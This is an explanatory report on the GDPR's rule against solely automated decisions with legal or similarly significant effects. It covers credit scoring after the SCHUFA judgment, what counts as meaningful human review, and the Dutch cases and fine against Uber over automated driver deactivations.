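# Human oversight and privacy review of automated decisions with legal effect on individuals

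## What the law requires and where the rule came from

In data protection law, automated decision-making means using software to reach a decision about a person without a human seriously weighing the outcome. The running example in this report is a hypothetical lender whose model scores 10,000 loan applications a month and refuses 3,000. Five employees are available to review cases, and an applicant can read the refusal on a screen before any of them has opened the file. Whether European law allows this depends mostly on one article of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

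Each applicant is a data subject, a person whose personal data the lender processes. The lender is the controller because it decides why and how to process the data, and it is responsible for the processing even if it bought the model from another company. The model uses income and payment history to predict the chance of repayment. This is profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Profiling alone does not decide the application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the steps: the organisation collects data, a model calculates a score from them, and a threshold determines the outcome. The lender chooses the threshold, and moving it can change the number of refusals from 3,000 to 2,000 or 4,000 without changing any applicant's score.

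An applicant who thinks the lender has broken the rules can complain to the supervisory authority, the public body that enforces a country's data protection law. The lender also has a data protection officer (DPO), an independent adviser on data protection whom many organisations must appoint. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, compare the DPO's job protection to tenure and stress that the DPO has duties beyond loyalty to the firm. They expect DPOs to make abuses harder to hide, because part of their work is documenting what the firm actually does with data.

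### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

The rule is in Article 22 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). The article's first paragraph gives the data subject a "right not to be subject" to certain decisions, namely those "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. Such processing includes profiling. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights, duties or legal status, such as a cancelled contract or a refused benefit. A refused loan usually changes no right, because nobody has a right to a loan. It can still affect a person about as seriously, and the GDPR's explanatory preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

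The article applies only to "solely" automated decisions, meaning those with no meaningful human involvement. A lender is therefore still covered if an employee approves every score without reading it. The EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, gave this interpretation in guidelines they adopted in 2017.

The phrase "right not to be subject" can be read as a right that applicants have to claim or as a prohibition. Under the first reading, the lender may let the model refuse all 3,000 people and deal only with those who object. Under the second, the lender needs a legal exception before it sends the first refusal, whether or not anyone objects. The Working Party read the phrase as a prohibition, and the Court of Justice of the European Union took the same view in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, a case about credit scores. The difference matters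 in practice because people who do not know that software refused them are unlikely to object.

The second paragraph lists three exceptions. A controller may take a solely automated decision if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the data subject, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the data subject has given explicit consent. The scope of each exception is contested, especially the meaning of "necessary" for a contract.

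Under the third paragraph, a controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must protect the data subject's rights and interests. At the very least, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A lender that relies on the contract exception must therefore offer these safeguards to all 3,000 of its refused applicants, even if only a few ever ask. These minimum rights do not extend to decisions that a statute authorises. In those cases, the statute itself must contain suitable safeguards, which can differ from one country to the next.

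The fourth paragraph covers sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin and religion, which the GDPR calls special categories. Even where an exception applies, a solely automated decision may not be based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to their use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Safeguards are required in both cases. So the lender cannot feed medical records into its model just because it needs a quick answer to make a contract.

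### From a French law to a European one

The idea dates back at least to the French law of 6 January 1978 on computing and liberties. According to PATSTEC's *Computers and Liberty Act*, an entry in a French catalogue of scientific heritage, the deputy Jean Foyer championed the law and a commission chaired by Tricot helped to prepare it. The law's first article required computing to serve every citizen and not to harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberties.

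Its second article contained two rules that differ by one word. In the text that the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, adopted at its last reading, no court decision that involved assessing human behaviour could be based on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. For decisions by public offices and private bodies, the Sénat's first-reading text barred such processing only as the *sole* basis ("seul fondement"). So a judge could not rest a decision on a computer profile at all, while a bank could if it also considered something else. (Rijo's summary includes "solely" in the rule for courts, but the Sénat's text does not.) The weaker wording, for public offices and private bodies, is the one that reappears in European law.

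France also set up an authority, the CNIL, to oversee the new law. The CNIL recorded in its first annual report that it began work on 5 December 1978 and that the law came fully into force on 1 January 1980.

Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive spread the idea across the EU. A directive requires member states to write national laws, whereas a regulation such as the GDPR applies directly. Article 15 applied only to fully automated decisions that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Bygrave (2000) called this protection a "qualified right" in *Minding the machine*. Few people seem to have used it. Researchers at FIDIS, a European network that studied identity and profiling, looked for case law on the article and found none.

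The absence of court cases is unlikely to mean that everybody was complying. Hoofnagle and colleagues write that the Directive was poorly enforced and poorly followed, and that fines for large data companies were often smaller than an entry-level engineer's yearly pay. The CNIL's maximum fine against Facebook in 2017 was €150,000.

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It kept the core of Article 15 and expressly named profiling. It loosened the rule by adding explicit consent as an exception, but tightened it by guaranteeing a minimum of human intervention and limiting the use of sensitive data. The bigger change was probably the size of the fines. Rijo links a fine of €825 million on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22, more than five thousand times the sum that Facebook faced in 2017.

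The United Kingdom has had its own replacement for Article 22 since 5 February 2026. Rijo summarises it as allowing automated decisions with safeguards, except where sensitive data are involved. California's rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" start to apply on 1 January 2027.

The EU's text may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would have turned Article 22 from a right with exceptions into a list of conditions for allowing solely automated decisions. Member states resisted. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, because it appeared to drop that redesign (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), kept the right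 not to be subject to such decisions and proposed only to clarify the contract exception. The governments settled their position on 21 October, and the Council announced it that day in a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had not yet agreed its own position. The 2016 wording remains the law until the two reach a deal.

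### Why insist on a human

One reason for the rule is to protect human dignity. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide to the article, explains the rule as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". Hoofnagle and colleagues quote Stefano Rodotà, one of the drafters of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He compared data protection to habeas corpus, the guarantee against unlawful imprisonment, and wanted to extend that guarantee from the physical body to the "electronic body". The dignity argument is much stronger for an automated refusal of benefits than for a spam filter, even though both can operate without a human, which is presumably why Article 22 applies only to decisions with serious effects.

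Error is a more practical reason for human review. A model that learns from past decisions can repeat their mistakes. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school in the 1980s that had far more applicants than places and developed a program to sort them. The program learned from the files of earlier years, when staff had made the selection, and it discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. But the prejudice in those files came from the staff, so putting one of them back in charge would not obviously have helped.

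Celeste and De Gregorio go further in *Digital Humanism*, arguing that automated decisions can in principle be more accurate, faster and fairer than human ones because machines can analyse far more data than people can. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, cautions that it matters whether software is compared with real human decisions, which are sometimes discriminatory, or with the decisions of an ideal world. As far as error is concerned, the case for Article 22 is therefore empirical. If the lender's five employees introduced more mistakes than they removed, error would be a reason not to involve them.

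The wish to be heard depends less on accuracy. In explaining Article 15 of the Directive, in a passage that FIDIS reproduces, the European Commission worried that people would lose the capacity to influence decisions if institutions judged them only by their "data shadow". A lender's records might show a missed payment that belongs to a namesake, or an income gap that was really parental leave. The applicant knows this, but the application form has no box for it. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that a customer refused on a lender's website does not even see why. Even if the lender's model is right 99 times in 100, an applicant can reasonably want a hearing, because theirs may be the hundredth case. That hearing must be able to change the result.

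The Commission also feared that a computer's output would have "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so that human decision-makers would give it too much weight and abdicate their own responsibility. This fear fits awkwardly with the remedy, because it is a reason to distrust both automated results and the person the law puts alongside them. Zuiderveen Borgesius makes a similar observation about people who "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to do anything else. A rule that asked only for a human somewhere in the process would not address this problem, so much depends on what that human does and when.

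### Before the decision, after it, or over the whole system

One option is for the lender to have its five employees take part before a decision takes effect. If an employee has the authority, competence, information and time to change the result, this is meaningful human involvement, and the decision is no longer solely automated. Time is the obvious difficulty. Five people each working 160 hours a month have 800 hours in total, which is 16 minutes for each of the 3,000 refusals if they do no other work. Reviewing all 10,000 applications would leave less than five minutes for each.

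The lender could instead let the model decide and have the employees review a refusal only when the applicant asks. This is human intervention under Article 22(3). If one in twenty refused applicants asked, the employees would have 150 cases a month and more than five hours for each. The other 2,850 refused applicants would get no human review, including any who were wrongly refused and did not know they could ask.

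These two roles are easy to confuse, partly because official sources use the same term for both. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a summary for the public, describes automated processing as processing without "human intervention" and also lists "human intervention" as a safeguard a person may obtain. Offering a review on request does not take a lender's automated refusals outside Article 22, though the shared term could suggest that it does. The refusal was solely automated when it took effect, so the lender still needs one of the exceptions, and the review is part of what the contract and consent exceptions require.

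The employees could also supervise the system as a whole. If refusals jump from 3,000 to 4,500 in the month after a software update, an employee who finds the fault and switches the model off may spare more people a wrong refusal than reviewing individual applications would. But that employee has not assessed any particular application, so this supervision doesn't make a given refusal less automated or give its recipient a hearing.

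The EU's AI Act, a separate law, adds similar supervisory duties, which it calls human oversight, for uses it lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) describes the postponement of the Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which will now apply from 2 December 2027.

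## Which outputs count as decisions with legal or similarly significant effects

A lender's software produces several outputs, such as an identity check and a score, before an applicant receives a refusal, and Article 22 covers only some of them. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a judgment on a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) derived from the article's wording three conditions that must all be met for it to apply: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

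### What a decision is

The GDPR does not define "decision". The legal guide *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* defines it as a choice between at least two alternatives that concerns an individual case and has an effect in the outside world. A lender makes a decision in this sense when it refuses an application, but not when it sets a threshold for all applicants, because a general rule does not concern an individual case. A mere recommendation doesn't count either, though the SCHUFA judgment makes that exclusion less certain.

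Even the output of a cash machine that follows a single if-then rule can count as a decision, because Article 22 depends on whether a human takes part, not on how sophisticated the software is. Under the guide's interpretation, however, a decision must involve some evaluation of the person. The guide therefore excludes a door lock that compares a fingerprint with a stored copy, because the lock identifies someone without evaluating them. The evaluation requirement comes from recital 71, a passage in the GDPR's preamble about decisions "evaluating personal aspects". Article 22 itself covers automated processing "including profiling", which suggests that other processing counts too, so a court could read the article more broadly.

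The person must also be "subject to" the decision. Someone who programs their own heating thermostat is not subject to its automated decisions, because they set the rules. A loan applicant is subject to the lender's automated decision even after ticking a box to accept automated processing, because the lender alone wrote the rules.

### What counts as an effect

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or status, and it is usually easy to recognise. For example, software has a legal effect if it refuses an application for citizenship, but not if it lists boots above sandals on a shop's website. Loan refusals are less clear, because the guide reports a prevailing view that they have no legal effect but also lists the rejection of a contractual offer among legal effects. Article 22 covers the refusal of an online loan whether or not the refusal has a legal effect.

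A non-legal effect counts only if it is about as serious as a legal one. To judge this, European regulators consider how far a decision affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the impact lasts, and whether it excludes or discriminates against them. Losing a job opportunity or a university place can easily be serious enough, but seeing an advert for a fashion shop normally isn't.

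Refused contracts fall between these extremes. The guide treats a refusal as significant if the contract serves a basic need, the person has no reasonable alternative, or the company has a duty to contract. An electricity supplier's refusal is therefore more likely to count as significant than a wine club's.

### How a credit score became a decision

Many lenders buy scores from a credit agency instead of building a model. Two companies then contribute to each refusal, so it is less clear which of them made the decision. SCHUFA, one such agency, places a person in a group of people with comparable characteristics and assumes the person will behave as the group did.

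*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a company refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

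The CJEU examined the three conditions in turn. It noted that Article 22 covers acts that affect a person significantly as well as acts with legal effects, and that under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". The court concluded that the term "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability.

The Court of Justice needed only one paragraph to find that the decision was solely automated, because SCHUFA's scoring fits the GDPR's definition of profiling and the Wiesbaden court had already described the calculation as automated.

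The CJEU assessed the score's effect by looking at how the bank used it. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The CJEU reasoned that if the bank draws that strongly on the score, the score significantly affects the applicant. All three conditions therefore held, and producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22(1).

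This argument combines facts about two companies, because the automation was at the agency and the effect was at the bank. It also infers that the score is a decision because it strongly influences one, and that inference is open to doubt on its own. A laboratory's blood test may determine what a doctor prescribes in almost all cases, but we would not normally say that the laboratory prescribed the drug.

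The court justified this step by pointing to the gap in protection that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could ask SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score, and SCHUFA could answer that it had made no decision and so did not owe her the information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions. The bank had made the decision but generally would not know how the score worked, so she would get no explanation from either company. Article 22's exceptions, safeguards and limits on sensitive data would also not apply to the score, although it had largely determined the outcome.

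This argument is convincing about information, but weaker as a reason to apply the whole of Article 22 to the agency, since a narrower rule could have required banks to obtain an explanation from the agency and pass it on. By calling the score a decision, the court also made scoring unlawful unless the agency can rely on one of the three exceptions. That can be difficult because an agency has no contract with the people it scores.

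### An energy contract that lasted one minute

In an Austrian case, an agent applied online for an electricity and gas contract on a man's behalf in October 2023. Within a minute, the supplier sent one email welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating. Its software had obtained a risk score from the credit agency KSV1870, and it apparently refused everyone who scored 400 or higher. The man said his score was 403.

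In September 2025, Austria's supervisory authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), rejected the supplier's argument that the refusal had no significant effect because the customer had since found another contract. The authority reasoned that he had spent time and money on the search and ended up with worse terms. It added that cancelling a contract one minute after it was formed could also count as a legal effect, particularly as a household needs energy. On this approach, a company cannot treat a refusal as insignificant merely because a competitor later accepts the customer.

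KSV1870 argued, as SCHUFA had, that it only provided information and did not decide how the supplier used it. The authority applied the CJEU's test and found that the score had been a determining criterion for the refusal, if not the only one. Both the score and the refusal therefore fell under Article 22(1).

The supplier nevertheless complied with Article 22 and KSV1870 did not, though both had also failed to inform the man properly. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month. The authority calculated that checking each by hand for 30 minutes would take 3,000 hours, the work of about 18 full-time employees, and accepted that automation was necessary for entering into the contracts. KSV1870 had no contract with the man, no consent from him and no statute that authorised the score. The result is odd because only the supplier had refused him, but it follows from treating the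 score as a separate decision.

### Can an agency know how its clients use a score?

The authority banned KSV1870 from calculating such scores about the man without his consent for use in automated decisions. To comply, the agency has to know how its clients use the scores. It may send the same score to a bank that refuses everyone below a fixed cutoff and to a landlord who barely looks at it. Under the SCHUFA test, the score counts as a decision when it goes to the bank but probably not when it goes to the landlord.

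Agencies have responded with contract terms that, according to the guide, oblige clients not to rely on a score solely or to a determining degree. These terms give an agency grounds for complaint against a client who ignores them, but the CJEU's test depends on what the client actually does, and the client's promise is at most evidence of that.

In practice, the dispute has therefore been about proof. An applicant usually cannot see how a bank uses a score, and the agency that produced it may not be able to either. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) presumed that a firm which pays for an agency's scores relies on them decisively, unless someone proves otherwise. Assuming that firms use the scores they buy is reasonable, but assuming that they rely on them decisively is a larger step, because a bank might pay for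 a score and still weigh it against income and savings.

Other courts have required more of complainants. The higher regional court in Munich, OLG München (2025), held that Article 22 does not protect people from the mere creation of a score. A person who wants to stop the scoring must show concretely that a company's decision in their own case rested solely, or at least decisively, on the score.

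Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled similarly in June 2026 that the mere possibility of an effect was not enough. It annulled a lower court's ruling about a mail-order company that had looked up a man's score in April 2019. The lower court had found that the company could automatically refuse to let customers pay by invoice or in instalments after a poor rating, but had not established that the company made any such decision about this man.

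Germany's Federal Court of Justice then took up the question on 21 October 2026, in four cases brought by people who wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. Nicolas (2026) reported in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that what matters is whether a company's decision about a contract depends decisively on the score. The court sent all four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). SCHUFA does not have to provide more information for now, but Hesse (2026) noted in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that the court strengthened consumers' position on proof.

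These rulings answer part of the objection, because an agency is liable under Article 22 only if somebody relied on its score in a particular case. But they also reopen part of the gap. Someone who wants to check a score before applying for a mortgage has not yet been refused, and so may have no right to the explanation that would reveal a mistake in time. Hubrig (2026) called the German rulings a dangerous change of course in a commentary titled *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts").

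### How strongly is "strongly"?

The CJEU did not say how much influence a score must have to count as a decision. It used "strongly" in one place and "a determining role" in another, and it gave no percentage. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave. The judgment therefore settles the case in which a poor score leads to refusal almost every time and leaves other cases to national courts.

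Suppose the hypothetical lender buys its scores, and 3,000 applicants a month fall below the agency's recommended line. If the lender refuses 2,950 of them, its conduct looks like that of the banks in the SCHUFA case. If it refuses 1,800 and lends to the other 1,200 after considering their savings, it is uncertain whether the score counts as a decision. A refusal rate of 60% is far from "almost all cases", but the score may still have been the reason many of the 1,800 were refused.

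A Bavarian ruling, *Immaterieller Schadensersatzanspruch infolge der Mitteilung eines automatisiert berechneten Bonitätsscores* (2025), would probably cover some of these cases. The court required the score to be an essential criterion for the company's decision, but not necessarily the only one. This test requires less reliance on the score than there was in the SCHUFA case, and a lender could not avoid it by adding a second criterion for appearance's sake.

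Because the standard is vague, a lender cannot be sure in advance whether it applies. But a fixed threshold would be easy to evade. If the law applied only when at least 95% of decisions followed the score, a lender could approve a few low scorers at random and stay at 94%. To help judge whether the standard applies, a lender can at least record how often its decisions depart from the score, and why.

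A solar company's case in Berlin could have tested this threshold. The company financed systems over 20 to 25 years and turned a customer away in May 2024 because of his SCHUFA score. PPC Land's *Solar firm loses GDPR fight over Schufa checks run before site visits* reports that the company's review department also considered the score of a partner who lived at the property, any negative credit entries, home ownership and technical feasibility. It would have been useful to know whether a score can play a determining role among so many factors.

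The Berlin administrative court decided the case on other grounds on 28 May 2026. The company had checked the customer's credit before visiting his home, although it had told him in its privacy notice that the check would come later. The court found that the early check lacked the legal basis that Article 6 requires for every use of personal data, and upheld the data protection authority's warning. A credit check can therefore be unlawful whether or not the resulting refusal counts as an automated decision.

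### Suspensions, flags and rankings

The effect of a temporary suspension depends mainly on what the account is for. Losing a photo-sharing account for a day does most people little harm. Lasting harm is a sign of significance, but a short suspension can still leave someone unable to pay rent. When Uber's software suspended drivers after a fraud flag, they immediately lost their income from the platform. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority applied Article 22 to those suspensions in a decision that Uber has appealed.

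A fraud flag that only puts a file in an investigator's queue normally has no legal or similarly significant effect, because nothing has yet changed for the person. That changes if the company freezes payments during the investigation, since the freeze is itself a decision with consequences. The flag may also have such an effect if investigators confirm nearly every one, because the SCHUFA reasoning could then apply. However, the argument from the gap in protection is weaker when the same organisation calculates the flag and decides what to do about it. In that case, it is more natural to ask whether the investigator's involvement is meaningful.

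Rankings of job applicants are harder to classify, because their effect depends on how many of the applications the recruiter reads. The guide says that automated pre-selection generally has no significant effect because it only prepares a human decision. That is reasonable if the recruiter reads every application. But if 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 20, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 380 without a human decision. Recital 71 gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers, so the guide's general rule seems too lenient toward employers.

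*Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, a 2026 journal article, proposes a different test for significance. Under this test, "transactional non-selection", where a person misses out on an opportunity, falls below the threshold. "Positional assessment", where software flags, downranks or sanctions a person in a way that changes their standing within a system and their access to later opportunities, crosses it. A taxi driver loses little when an app passes them over for one ride, but the loss continues if the app lowers their priority for all future rides. A fraud flag that stays on someone's record after the investigator has closed the file would also change their position.

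The proposal works well for identifying harm that no single transaction reveals, but it is less reliable for ruling harm out. The GDPR itself gives the refusal of an online loan as an example of a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, even though it looks like non-selection because one lender has turned down one application. A job applicant whose application the recruiter never reads may likewise have lost a year's salary, even if no other employer sees the ranking.

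The same article argues that a series of automated steps can fall under Article 22 together, even if each is too small to do so alone. Suppose an app reduces a driver's rides by 3% every week. After ten weeks, the driver gets about 26% fewer rides than at the start. Treating the steps as one decision describes the driver's situation better than looking at them separately, but it leaves open when the decision happened. The company needs to know this if it must have an exception in place beforehand.

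### Prices, adverts and good news

A personalised price can have the effect of a refusal. The guide regards small price differences as insignificant, and paying €52 instead of €50 for shoes does a customer little harm. But suppose the lender refuses nobody and charges most applicants 6% interest and those with low scores 35%. The higher rate excludes people who cannot afford it about as effectively as a refusal would.

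Targeted adverts usually fall below the threshold. In support, the guide cites the separate right to object to direct marketing, which would be less necessary if Article 22 already prohibited most targeting. But an advert's effect depends on who receives it. If an advertiser picks out people in financial difficulty and shows them high-interest loans every day, some will borrow and fall further into debt. The same advert would probably have no effect on a wealthy reader.

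When the lender's software approves a loan, it creates a contract and a duty to repay, which is clearly a legal effect. Article 22(1) does not require the effect to be bad. The guide nevertheless holds that the article covers only adverse decisions, citing the official reasons for a failed reform of German data protection law, which took the same view. This fits the article's purpose, since people seldom need protection from a decision that grants their request. The exclusion covers only fully favourable decisions, so it would not apply to an applicant who requests €10,000 and gets €5,000.

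The lender needs an exception only for its 3,000 monthly refusals on the guide's reading, but for all 10,000 decisions on a literal reading. The contract exception might cover the approvals anyway. If the lender used health data, however, Article 22(4) would restrict its automated approvals as well as its refusals on the literal reading.

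## When human involvement is meaningful

Article 22 covers only decisions that are solely automated, so it does not apply to a lender's refusals if a person really takes part in each one. The lender then needs none of the three exceptions, and Article 22 does not require it to offer a review afterwards. The lender may also have to explain less to applicants. Metikoš (2023) describes an unsettled debate over whether the GDPR's right to useful information about automated decisions covers all of them or only those within Article 22.

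It is hard for an outsider to check whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision. A lender can add a "confirm" button to its software and require an analyst to approve each refusal, and the applicant will get the same letter as before. The Article 29 Working Party's 2017 guidelines rule out this kind of fabricated involvement, such as an employee routinely applying automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result.

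In a letter to the Dutch parliament (the Staten-Generaal), the government read the SCHUFA judgment as applying Article 22 even when a human takes the final decision, if the outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated probability. On this reading, whether the article applies depends on how much the person contributes to the result. Regulators have tried to break that contribution down into factors an organisation can check.

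### What a reviewer needs

Later regulators have built on the Working Party's formula, which requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision, considers all the relevant data, and does more than make a token gesture. In a 2020 guide to AI, Spain's authority, the AEPD, similarly asked for a competent person, authorised to change the decision, whose action is significant and not symbolic.

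The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tried to turn the formula into practical advice. Its draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025), draws on the European guidelines, research, court decisions and the experience of its own staff. Despite its title, the draft covers human involvement in the decision itself, not only review on request. It has chapters on people, technology and design, process, and governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention*. The authority published the final version on 23 July 2025.

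The United Kingdom's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a more detailed list of criteria in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. UK law now defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so the ICO is interpreting the wording of the statute.

All four regulators require reviewers to have the authority to change the result. The ICO asks for both the discretion to alter a decision and the ability to influence the outcome. According to the summary in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the Dutch draft also requires reviewers to overrule the algorithm when a case warrants it. Reviewers can easily have this authority in policy but not in practice. If an analyst can confirm a refusal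 with one click but must write a memo and find a manager to reverse it, most analysts will probably stop reversing refusals.

The UK draft is more specific about reviewers' competence than the European guidelines. The ICO expects reviewers to have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. A lender's analysts should know, for example, that the model treats a short credit history as a sign of risk, which makes it unreliable for someone who moved to the country last year. They do not necessarily need to understand the mathematics behind the model.

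Some systems may be too opaque for any training to help. Organisations that responded to the Dutch consultation described some algorithms as virtually impossible to follow, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. The ICO warns that profiling is often too complex for reviewers to fully explain or challenge. A lender using such a system would need a simpler model, or analysts who assess each application before they see the score.

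The regulators differ most clearly on which facts the reviewer must consider. The ICO refers to the relevant data and factors "on which the decision was based". The final Dutch guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

Suppose an applicant's income dropped for eight months because of parental leave, and the lender's data include the drop but not the reason. On a literal reading of the ICO's wording, an analyst who confirms the income figures are correct has considered the right data. Under the Dutch guidance, the analyst should also consider why the income fell. The ICO calls its criteria non-exhaustive, so it may well expect more than its wording requires. The Dutch approach fits the purpose of human involvement better,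 since an analyst who has only the model's data will mostly repeat its work. It also takes longer, because someone has to find the missing facts.

Neither the European guidelines nor the ICO's list sets a minimum time per case, but reviewers need enough time to meet the other requirements. For example, nobody can consider all the relevant data in two minutes if the file takes ten minutes to read.

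The ICO is stricter about timing. The review must happen before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. In one ICO example, a bank's software decides in real time whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and no employee looks at a case unless the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO concludes that the decision lacks meaningful human involvement.

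The reviewer must also use their own judgement, which is the hardest part to observe. Under the UK draft, reviewers should apply the criteria to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. If the lender's employees carefully examined 300 of the 3,000 monthly refusals, the other 2,700 would still be solely automated. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human took part.

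A description of a process may reveal little about whether human involvement is meaningful. In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, and it would be if the manager asked whether the trains had been running or the clock was wrong. But the same description would fit a manager who only confirmed that the system had counted five late arrivals, which would be close to a token gesture.

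### The risk team in Kraków

Dutch courts have applied these ideas in a series of cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers lost much of the first round in March 2021. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), the court in Amsterdam found that they had not shown that Uber's matching of drivers with passengers had a legal or significant effect. The court reached the same conclusion about Ola's earnings profiles, irregularity detection and trip assignment, but not about its automated penalties and deductions for invalid rides, because these took money from drivers directly.

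The following month the court ordered Uber to reinstate, within a week, drivers whom an algorithm had dismissed. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that Uber also had to pay €3,536.89 in costs. But this was a default judgment, so the court did not test any evidence about what Uber's staff had done.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined such evidence in a ruling of 4 April 2023. Uber had sent four drivers messages saying it had permanently deactivated their accounts for fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that software called ERAF first applied dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Uber said two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to analyse other facts besides the software's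 output. As Uber described it, this arrangement would pass most of the regulators' test.

The court wanted to know what the team had done in each driver's case. For three of the four drivers, Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that it had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. The court therefore treated those three deactivations as solely automated. Uber had not shown that the Kraków team's investigations were "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had based its decision on a conversation with a suspended driver.

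The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber stated, and the driver did not dispute, that it had held a personal interview before the deactivation. The court found this enough to make actual human involvement plausible.

The court ruled that Uber had failed to show that its Kraków team did more than rubber-stamp the software's results, without establishing that the team had actually done so. Placing the burden of proof on the company is reasonable, because a driver cannot see what happens in an office in another country. However, a company with conscientious reviewers could still lose if it keeps poor records.

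BDK Advokati go further and conclude that people must have a real opportunity to express their view before the organisation decides. The ruling on the fourth driver does not require this, since the court used the interview as evidence that a human had taken part. A reviewer might also decide fairly from documents alone. But an interview is difficult to invent afterwards and can bring out facts that the software never had, so a company would be unwise to suspend people for alleged fraud without one.

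Once the court had classified the three deactivations as solely automated, Uber had to give those drivers information about the decisions. The company argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks, but the court ruled that this did not justify withholding everything. Ola lost a similar dispute on the same day. According to WageIndicator, the court found that Ola had wrongly rejected drivers' requests and that PDF files did not meet the requirement for machine-readable data. The drivers had asked for the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles that Ola kept on them. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* describes how such scores are used in automated decisions about work and pay.

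Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 the district court found that the company had still not given two of the drivers enough information, and the penalties came to €584,000, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. Workers in Spain may get such information more easily. *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Royal Decree 723/2026 gives firms 30 working days to answer requests from existing workers.

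### The fine of €824,990,000

A separate complaint led to a much larger penalty. In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to France's authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 French Uber drivers. Because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, the Dutch authority led the investigation, in cooperation with the CNIL. It fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and confirmed the fine publicly four days later. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, €1.2 billion in 2023 for transferring data to the United States.

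The decision concerns incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection authorities that replaced the Working Party. The signs of fraud included unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

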